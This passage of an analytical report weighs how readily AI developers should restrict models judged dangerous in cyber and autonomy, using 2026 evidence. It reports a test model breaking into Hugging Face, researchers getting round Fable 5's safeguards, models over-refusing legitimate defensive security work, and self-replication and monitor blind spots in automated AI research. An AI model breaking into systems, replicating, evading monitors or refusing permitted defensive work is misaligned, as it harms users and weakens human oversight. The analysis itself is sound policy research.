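The last row comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The ledger probably missed many fixes, because VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) identified 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger listed as fixed. But even 12% is far below the half defenders would need in the extended model. If the May and late-November counts are comparable, maintainers fixed about 19 flaws a week, and fixing the remaining 4,458 at that rate would take more than four years.

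Some of the delay is temporary, since maintainers had only recently received many of the reports. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Schneier (2026), however, thought something was wrong with the data and objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* to Anthropic's refusal to release details.

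Organisations that own their code fix it much faster. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its business customers used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes this partly to customers fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. These finds may therefore have provided a lot of protection, but unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not published how severe the flaws were or what share were fixed.

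VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. The company takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number could equally mean that defenders patched these flaws in time, and it does not cover the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has not yet made public.

### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained to find and exploit flaws, to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026 and designated it Critical in cyber. According to CNA, OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. They had also developed working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber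 To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same testing system, had produced exploits for 166.

These are OpenAI's own figures, although Mozilla assigned the severity ratings and one of its senior engineers publicly praised the model. Mozilla has released fixes for many of the Firefox flaws, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). For Linux, OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and was still working on other fixes, but did not say how many fixes had reached users. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, adding that this "sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*.

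The number of Linux exploits is also less alarming than it seems. The exploits let someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it, so an attacker would first need another way to get access.

The Firefox result suggests that defenders have more flaws left to find than the simple model implies. Mozilla had already searched the browser with several generations of leading AI models, and a newer one still found 81 serious flaws. N is not fixed in practice, because each more capable AI model can find flaws that earlier ones could not. Defenders who have found nearly every flaw that one AI model can detect may have most of the detectable flaws still to find when the next arrives.

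Finding a flaw early can still stop attacks. Two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which security researchers demonstrate exploits, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw found with GPT-5.5. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew. Those entries may have relied on the patched flaw, in which case one fix blocked exploits from several independent teams.

### Evidence that attackers gain

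The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether advanced models can complete a whole attack on simulated networks that it builds. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish both simulations. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed one of them, the 32-step network attack, in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 for Mythos Preview and 2 for GPT-5.5. The difference between 6 and 7 means little with so few attempts.

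This simulation is becoming too easy to measure differences between the best models, but harder tests still show rapid gains. Irregular, a security firm working with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 attack challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results establish technical skill, but they are weaker evidence that a model could defeat a company whose staff notice an intruder and shut off access.

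Criminals and governments already use AI models in attacks. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that Anthropic uncovered in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations within a month and demanded ransoms of up to $500,000. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to do 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against companies and government agencies. The criminal case is better evidence of uplift, because a state has skilled hackers and could have run much of its campaign without AI.

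Neither case required a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Attackers have since moved closer to finding new flaws themselves. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Google has confirmed the first zero-day exploit that real attackers developed with AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in November 2026 Google also found an exposed server with an attacker's system for researching and weaponising vulnerabilities. Models under test have also broken into outside systems without authorisation, so a dangerous capability can cause harm even when no user intends it.

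Google's figures for 2026 do not show defenders pulling ahead. ITPro reports that the monthly number of newly disclosed flaws more than doubled between the start of the year and October, and that the number attackers exploited followed a similar trend. If both doubled, attackers exploited about the same share of flaws but twice as many in total. Causes other than AI may have contributed to these increases.

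Developers can detect and stop attackers who use models on the developers' servers, but not those who run open-weight models on their own computers. In May, Anthropic expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. Defenders' head start lasts only until one of these companies publishes such a model's weights or releases it without strong safeguards. After that, restricting Mythos Preview prevents much less harm. Even a one-year head start would be much shorter than the four years open-source maintainers would need to clear their current backlog.

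Anthropic is shortening its deadline for publishing software flaws because it expects other people to find the same ones. From January 2027, it will give software makers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before publishing it, according to Help Net Security. A shorter deadline pushes makers to act and lets users protect themselves sooner, but it also gives attackers the details of any flaw that makers are too busy to fix in time.

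### Systems that people cannot patch quickly

Anthropic's new deadline has an exception for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update. A browser can update itself overnight, but a power company may have to shut down equipment and test it before changing the software. Some industrial controllers and medical devices run software that its makers no longer patch. Finding a flaw in these systems may help attackers immediately but barely help defenders.

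The security company Dragos tested OpenAI models on a mock power plant in a controlled laboratory. A model given almost no information found two previously unknown flaws in engineering software for protective relays, the devices that cut the current when something goes wrong. The flaws exposed the settings that determine when the relays act. Finding them was useful to the software's maker, but a plant that cannot install the fix remains vulnerable.

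Defenders have other options, such as disconnecting old equipment from the internet or removing unneeded features. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* gives the example of OpenSSH, a program for controlling computers remotely. After Anthropic reported unnecessary exposure, OpenSSH's developers put about 20% of its code out of reach of anyone who has not logged in. Once installed, such a change protects against all the flaws in that code, so defenders do not have to find each one before an attacker does.

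### Which harms people can undo

A missed cyber capability can lead to harms that differ greatly in reversibility.

| Harm | What people can restore | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen data | Passwords and payment cards, by replacing them | The secrecy of medical records, designs and private messages |
| Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays | Files, if the victim has clean backups | Lost working time, and the secrecy of anything the attacker copied first |
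| Power cut | Supply, often within hours if the equipment is intact | Lives lost during the cut |
| Damaged power equipment | Supply, after repairs that can take months | Lives and production lost in the meantime |
| Hospital disruption | Records and appointments | The health of patients whose treatment came too late |

Victims can repair a breach only after they discover it. The Hacker News describes how hackers linked to China kept hidden access to American organisations' systems. Such intrusions can go unnoticed for long periods, while the victim keeps losing secrets that no later patch can recover.

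The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread through computers that still lacked a Windows patch Microsoft had released two months earlier. The National Health Service in England cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments as a result. Hospitals recovered their computers within days, but the harm was only partly reversible because patients' care had been delayed.

Cyber harm is therefore usually easier to reverse than a pandemic, but the exceptions tend to involve systems that are also hard to patch. Power plants and hospitals are slow to patch, and attacks on them can kill people, so defenders gain least from a newly discovered vulnerability in some of the places where an attack would do the most damage. If a company bases its threshold for dangerous capability on an average across all cyber attacks, the threshold will be too high for a model that is especially good at attacking these systems.

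### What early access does to the bar

How much a cyber capability helps defenders depends on who can use it first and how quickly defenders can fix the flaws it finds. It helps a lot when a browser maker gets the model before attackers do, and much less when volunteer maintainers receive reports of thousands of flaws they have no time to fix. It could even make equipment that nobody can update less safe, if publicity about a flaw reaches attackers who would not have found it themselves.

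This weakens the usual argument for a high bar. In the invented example, safeguards in cyber cost $4 billion and averted $10 billion of harm if the model was dangerous, which gave a bar of 40%. Suppose $3 billion of that cost is protection that defenders lose, and the company preserves two-thirds of that protection by letting vetted defenders keep using the model. The cost then falls to $2 billion and the bar to 20%. So when a model is very useful to defenders, the company has a reason to give them early access, which lowers the cost of restricting everyone else.

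The bar should rise again as defenders install fixes. If their work halves the harm that safeguards would avert, from $10 billion to $5 billion, the bar returns to 40%. A company could therefore designate a new cyber model on fairly weak evidence and relax the restrictions later, provided it tracks how many patches defenders have installed rather than how many flaws have been found. If a more capable model arrives before defenders finish patching, there may be no safe time to relax the restrictions.

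## Cyber: what over-restriction costs defenders

Giving vetted defenders early access makes it easier to justify restricting a model. How much easier depends on how much help defenders lose when a company restricts the model, and how many of them can get it back by proving who they are.

### Refusals in a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, provides the most detailed measurement. It covers 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of American students defend working networks against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender with permission to do the work. Three models refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%.

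| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model | 6.6% |
| System hardening (changing settings to keep attackers out) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained attack vocabulary such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. But the published percentages imply that only about 118 requests contained such words, accounting for about 36 of the 291 refusals. Campbell and colleagues also found that attack words and claims of authority predicted refusals barely better than chance, while a numerical representation of the whole request predicted them well. The models seem to react to requests whose meaning resembles an attack, regardless of wording.

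Students who stated their authority, for example by saying they were on the defending team, were refused more often than the rest (21.8% against 11.6%). When the researchers removed those statements and left the tasks unchanged, the rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers make the same claims, which is a good reason not to rely on them, but here the claims made refusals of honest users more likely. The highest rate in the study, 50% for requests with both attack words and a claim of authority, seems to come from only about ten requests.

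The counting method is weak because a program searched the answers for stock phrases, including "could be used for" and "potentially malicious", which might easily appear in a helpful answer about malware. When three of the researchers read 200 answers, they counted 35% as refusals, while the program counted 50%. Their figures imply that the program wrongly flagged 35 answers and missed 5 real refusals. If it made errors at the same rates on the full set, about 100 of the 291 answers it flagged were not refusals, but it missed about as many real ones, so the 12.2% refusal rate could still be roughly right. The differences between tasks are less certain, because the misleading phrases are probably more common in some tasks than in others.

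The students worked under time pressure, and the study covers single requests with no chance to rephrase. One refused request was for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network every five seconds, which an employer might also question if a professional proposed it. The study does not report whether any team lost points because of refusals. All three models date from 2024, and no developer had designated them as dangerous in cyber, so the refusals came from their ordinary training. The study is therefore evidence of how poorly targeted caution affects defenders, but it can't measure how much a designation would add to that effect.

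### Complaints about newer models

Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Claude Fable 5 into four groups, and classifiers check each request. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals do every day, such as penetration testing and writing exploits. They block a large fraction of low-risk requests, though they allow many. They are meant to allow debugging, log analysis and the repair of known flaws.

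In cyber, as in biology, Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Most public complaints come from people who sell security services, and they give examples rather than measurements. One vendor told SecurityBrief that Anthropic had reported wrongly blocking about 5% of requests to Fable 5, but that the vendor's own tests had triggered the safeguards significantly more often. It said the safeguards frequently sent its questions to a weaker model, even over routine terms such as "CVE", the standard label for a catalogued flaw. Both accounts could be right. If the 5% covers all harmless requests and one in ten of those concerns security, the classifiers could be blocking as many as half of the harmless security requests.

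In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), who works for the incident response vendor Cisco Talos, makes the strongest complaint about models refusing to help defenders in emergencies. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual commercial model to help investigate, but the model refused, and the company lost time (Bianco does not say how much) switching to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. He argues that most organisations could not have switched so quickly, because running open-weight models is not their business.

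An engineer with no security product to sell had a similar experience. *Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, 2026) describes how he asked Claude to look for weaknesses in his own company's product. Claude found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, hosted on servers in the European Union.

These accounts show that restrictions block real defensive work, but they are weak evidence of how often, because people who met no obstacle had no reason to write. For a rough estimate of the lost time, suppose a million security workers each make ten requests a working day, and each refusal wastes five minutes of work valued at $60 an hour. At the 12.2% refusal rate from the student competition, refusals would cost about $1.4 billion a year, and at 5% about $0.6 billion. Both figures are well below the $4 billion in the invented cyber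 example. The rest would have to come from the developer's lost sales and from attacks that defenders fail to stop, and none of the complaints includes an estimate of either.

### The recall of Fable 5

Defenders lost access to an entire model in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 worldwide. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

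The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many less capable models could find the same flaws, and all eight that the company tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the finding was weak evidence of danger, because a model with no unusual abilities would have been just as likely to produce it.

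Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but some outsiders supported it. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said the prompts supported defensive work. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Axios also reports that officials were worried about Chinese access to Mythos, a concern that testing the Amazon method can't resolve. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details, so outsiders can't rule out that officials have better evidence, but the order looks like a false alarm based on what is public.

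In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, within three weeks of the recall, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more routine coding, so some of the disruption to legitimate users continued after the recall ended.

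The recall was so broad partly because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. A company that already knows who its users are can restrict some and keep serving the rest.

### How a defender gets verified access

Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, applicants need a paid Claude plan, a developer account with billing, or a linked account with a cloud provider or another supported platform. At least under the July rules, they also had to let Anthropic retain their data. An engineer complains on ./techtipsy that the company also asks for an identity card or passport and takes several working days to answer. But AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom the safeguards blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon.

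Once Anthropic approves an organisation, an administrator must assign access to particular workspaces. The programme had a single level until October 2026, when Anthropic introduced three tiers covering its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Fintable (2026) reproduces an email in which Anthropic tells an applicant that ransomware development stays blocked for everyone, and that approved users can appeal if the safeguards block work that their approval covers.

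OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that it later added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work. The programme is now called Daybreak Access. Applicants describe their organisation, their security skills and the defensive work they plan, and OpenAI may turn them down. Individuals must be at least 18, and OpenAI's listed eligibility checks for them include identity, account security and hardware security keys, small devices that prove who is logging in.

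OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises most companies to start with the Blue tier, which covers defending their own systems. The Red tier needs separate approval and makes an organisation eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber, the model that found the Firefox and Linux flaws, has its own requirements.

Both programmes are easier for large companies to join, though neither is limited to them. A volunteer who maintains open-source software and uses a free Claude account cannot apply to Anthropic, although volunteers have to fix many of the flaws that Anthropic's models find. According to a reply in *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a discussion on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, enterprise teams can join through Cursor but individual subscribers can't. Firms that have promised clients not to let an AI company keep their data need a separate arrangement to join.

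OpenAI also considers how far an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general, which favours security vendors over a small shop that only wants to protect its own website. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted ArmorCode in August, and a company of that kind can easily make such a case. Foreign defenders faced the clearest exclusion in June, when American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 while Anthropic's international partners had to wait.

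### Whether attackers will use open-weight models anyway

Bianco and the ./techtipsy engineer both argue that restrictions barely affect attackers, who can choose a model that doesn't refuse. Bianco says that after developers banned state-backed hackers, the hackers moved to models on their own computers. IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* describes GLM-5.2 as equal to Anthropic's Mythos on benchmarks, without naming the benchmarks. If GLM-5.2 also matched Mythos in real attacks, restricting Mythos would prevent very little harm.

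A common reply is that restrictions still slow down weaker attackers, who may not know how to run a large model or repair its mistakes. The criminal with limited skills who stole data from 17 organisations in 2025 used Anthropic's coding agent although open-weight models were already available, so convenience evidently matters to some attackers. But restricting the most convenient models may not protect anyone for long, since the ./techtipsy engineer didn't need his own hardware to use GLM 5.3, and a criminal could rent a similar service.

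A better reply is to restrict only what open-weight models cannot yet do. Anthropic says it wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can find, and to block only the harder discoveries. Its draft scale for rating ways around the safeguards works similarly. In the scale's example, someone tricks a model into finding Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of software. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. Under this approach, a restriction should end once open-weight models catch up, but Fable 5's safety margin is so large that it still blocks many requests that other models would answer.

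Defenders can also use open-weight models, as Hugging Face and the ./techtipsy engineer both did to get their work done. If these models are good enough for attackers, a restriction prevents less misuse but also does less harm to defenders. It may still hinder defenders more than attackers, because a company may have rules against sending its code to an unfamiliar model that a criminal doesn't have to follow.

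### What vetting does to the bar

The table extends the earlier cyber example, where defenders' lost protection made up $3 billion of the safeguards' $4 billion cost. It varies how much of that protection vetting restores, and how much of the $10 billion of harm happens anyway because attackers switch models. "None" means no probability is high enough to justify the safeguards.

| Lost protection that vetting restores | Cost of safeguards | Bar if nobody switches | Bar if half the harm happens anyway | Bar if four-fifths happens anyway |
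|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 billion | 40% | 80% | None |
| One-third | $3 billion | 30% | 60% | None |
| Two-thirds | $2 billion | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| All | $1 billion | 10% | 20% | 50% |

Good vetting can therefore cut the bar by half or more, but attackers can cancel the gain by switching models. The last two columns are somewhat too high because they assume defenders never switch. If half the harm happens anyway and defenders recover half their lost protection by using open-weight models, the safeguards cost $2.5 billion without vetting, and the bar is 50% rather than 80%.

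Excluding honest defenders raises the bar for designating a cyber model more than admitting impostors does. If vetting restores two-thirds of the lost protection, the bar is 20%. It rises only to 22% if false applicants and stolen accounts let through a tenth of the harm that the safeguards would otherwise avert. But if vetting excludes so many small firms, volunteers and foreign applicants that it restores only a third of the lost protection, the bar should be 30%. A developer that designates a model at 20% because defenders can apply for access should therefore publish how many of these applicants it approves and how long they wait.

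## Autonomous replication and automated AI research: whether misses compound

A company that wrongly clears a model in biology or cyber can still judge its next model correctly. In autonomy, the wrongly cleared model may help to build and test the next one, so one mistake can lead to others. The case for a very low bar in autonomy depends largely on how strong this effect is.

Autonomy includes two capabilities. In autonomous replication, a model copies itself to computers outside its developer's control and keeps the copies running. In automated AI research, a model does work that improves later models. Replication is dangerous because the model acts without permission, but automated research can be dangerous even if the model does only what its developer asks.

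### Copies that make copies

To replicate, a model has to obtain its own weights, buy or steal computing power, start a copy, and keep it running after somebody notices. The first step is trivial if the developer has published the weights.

The harm depends partly on how many new copies each copy makes, on average, before people shut it down. If the average is 0.5, one escape leads to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 copies in total. If the average is 0.9, the total is 10. If it is above 1, the number of copies keeps growing until defenders improve or the copies run out of computers. Pathogens spread in a similar way, but a large model needs expensive chips, and the owner of those chips can switch them off.

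The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* separates tests of self-replication from tests of AI research, and describes both as simplified. As in biology, failing such tests is more informative than passing them, because hosting companies and security teams would try to stop the model in the real world. A pass also does not show whether a model would ever try.

Breaking into outside systems, as an OpenAI model did at Hugging Face, is only one step towards replication.

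A low threshold for applying safeguards is still easy to defend here, because the safeguards burden legitimate users very little. Developers already need to protect their model weights from theft, and few customers would notice closer monitoring of the company's own computer use.

### How one miss leads to others

Suppose a company doesn't recognise that a model can greatly speed up AI research, and gives it research work without extra safeguards. The next model arrives sooner and is better at research, so the one after that arrives sooner still.

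Testers also have less time. If a company spends a third of each cycle on testing, shortening the cycle from six months to three cuts testing from two months to one. That is too short to repeat the eight-week biology trial with beginners. Underestimating a model's ability to automate AI research can therefore lead testers to miss a dangerous biology capability.

The company may also give some of the testing to the model it misjudged. Suppose independent testers miss a serious fault one time in ten, but the misjudged model misses it half the time. If each round of testing is independent of the others, the chance that three rounds all miss the fault rises from 1 in 1,000 with the independent testers to 1 in 8 with the model.

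Automated systems already do most of the checking at Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people see about 50 of them. If the automated reviewers share a blind spot with the agents, people have few chances to notice it.

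Let r be the effect of each round as a fraction of the round before. The total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

times the first effect, provided r is below 1. That is 2 times at r = 0.5 and 10 times at r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

In the invented autonomy example, the safeguards cost $2 billion and averted $40 billion of harm, so the bar was 5%. The table shows what happens if the first effect accounts for only $4 billion of that harm and the rest depends on r.

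| r | Total, as a multiple of the first effect | Harm averted ($ billion) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 40 | 5% |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit | 0% |

On these assumptions, the 5% bar requires an r of 0.9. Someone who expects no compounding should wait for a 50% chance of danger.

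An analyst who is unsure about r should average the multiples rather than the values of r. If r is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, the average multiple is 6 and the bar is about 8%. Using the average r of 0.7 would give a bar of 15%. Any chance that r is 1 or more makes the average infinite, the same problem that heavy-tailed losses cause elsewhere.

The formula assumes that the rounds never stop, but a company can intervene once it discovers its mistake. If it intervenes after the first effect and three more rounds, the total is 3.4 times the first effect at r = 0.9 and 5.4 times at r = 1.2. The bars are then about 15% and 9%, so finding the mistake early may matter more than whether r is slightly below or above 1.

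The length of each round also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capabilities cannot grow towards infinity by a fixed date unless the time per round rapidly approaches zero. At r = 1.2, with six months per round, the effect of each round takes almost two years to double.

### How much faster research has become

According to Anthropic's index, the share of its AI research that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

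The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). This is an example of Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into the same limit, with human review becoming the bottleneck as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

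Claude also produced the ratings. According to Vlădescu (2026), in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași*, one agent found about 15,000 research activities in company records, another investigated how people and models had carried them out, and a third scored the AI's contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

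AI agents can also do most of the work on a research project without producing good research. In two case studies published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

In August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic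 using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires research to run at roughly double its normal speed for a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra, who thinks the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work. Treating METR's interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true speedup is above 2x. That is twice the 20% bar in the table at r = 0.6, so on those costs a company should designate without waiting for proof.

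There are good reasons to doubt the 1.9 estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

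AI also may not have caused all of the acceleration. METR guesses that it caused perhaps 80%, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. If so, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

### How strong the feedback is

Research can run twice as fast without the gain compounding. The best public basis for estimating r comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They multiply three quantities:

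1. how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster
2. how much a more capable model adds to research effort
3. how much better algorithms add to a model's capability.

If the product exceeds 1, AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues set the first quantity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5, measuring capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the product to exceed 1, the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point has to add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach that threshold.

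The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, compared with little or no clear benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above that model, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives about 0.6, a rough stand-in for r. One miss would then cause 2.5 times its initial harm, which is worth taking seriously but does not justify a bar near zero.

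The true figure for that period was probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain. They also point out that human labour is only part of research, citing an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If staff time accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in staff productivity multiplies total effort by only about 1.6, and r falls to about 0.2.

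But the feedback seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. By October, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model said they were 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

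The result depends heavily on how long that doubling took. METR estimates the pace at 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 16 points a year, or roughly 30 points a year. At that pace, r would be about 0.45 if productivity doubled over four months and about 0.9 if it doubled over two. Informal staff polls that leave so wide a range are not a sound basis for setting a bar.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The feedback could also fade if AI is good at improving only some parts of training, because the other parts would eventually limit progress. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck over the next year, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

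Looking at one company may also miss some of the feedback. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows that companies can be below the critical level individually but above it together, because they learn from each other. Suppose two similar companies each have an r of 0.6 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's. The combined r is 1.1, so gains grow from round to round, which neither company could sustain alone.

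### Why outsiders find out late

Burtsev also finds that a process that has just passed the critical level looks much like ordinary fast progress. Companies can speed up progress by buying more computers without changing r, while an r slightly above 1 may produce little visible acceleration at first. Identifying compounding therefore requires measuring the feedback over several generations of models, because the slope of a benchmark graph is not enough.

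Tests take time to detect a crossed threshold too. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model testing as a search for the highest level of danger a model can reach. If tests cover the levels above the threshold evenly, the chance of detecting that a model has crossed it is

1 − e^(−kd),

where d is how far past the threshold the model is and k is how likely the tests are to detect each extra step. Suppose d is in months of progress at the old pace and k is 0.1. The tests then have an even chance of detecting the crossing when the model is 7 months past the threshold, and a 90% chance only at 23 months. If progress doubles in speed but testers need as long as before to build harder tests, models get twice as far past the threshold before those tests are ready.

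Outsiders face a further delay because they see only released models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. thezvi argues that someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump with Mythos followed by progress at the old pace, and that the continuing acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included.

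Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development, so the evidence has to come from inside companies. In biology, outsiders can run laboratory trials with a released model, and in cyber, victims and security firms can report attacks. But a mistake about automated research may produce no visible victim until much later, and the people best placed to find the mistake work for the company that made it.

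In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February finding of very low risk from automated research. METR explains in an updated review that Claude had passed most of the available autonomy tests, so the finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if all 16 had agreed, up to one in six of their colleagues could plausibly have disagreed. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out large accelerations short of full automation.

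Anthropic expressed more confidence in the public version of the August report than in the private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic privately estimated the speed-up at just under 2 and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. Readers of the public version learned only that research was not yet twice as fast. When the estimate is so close to the threshold, that difference could change a decision about designation.

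METR's November assessment gave outsiders a second opinion but little way to check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. The concern is legitimate because sharing methods could strengthen the feedback between companies. But the public can compare only the conclusions, so an error shared by Anthropic and METR could go unnoticed. Giving several independent reviewers confidential access would reduce this risk without publishing the methods.

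### What a false alarm costs

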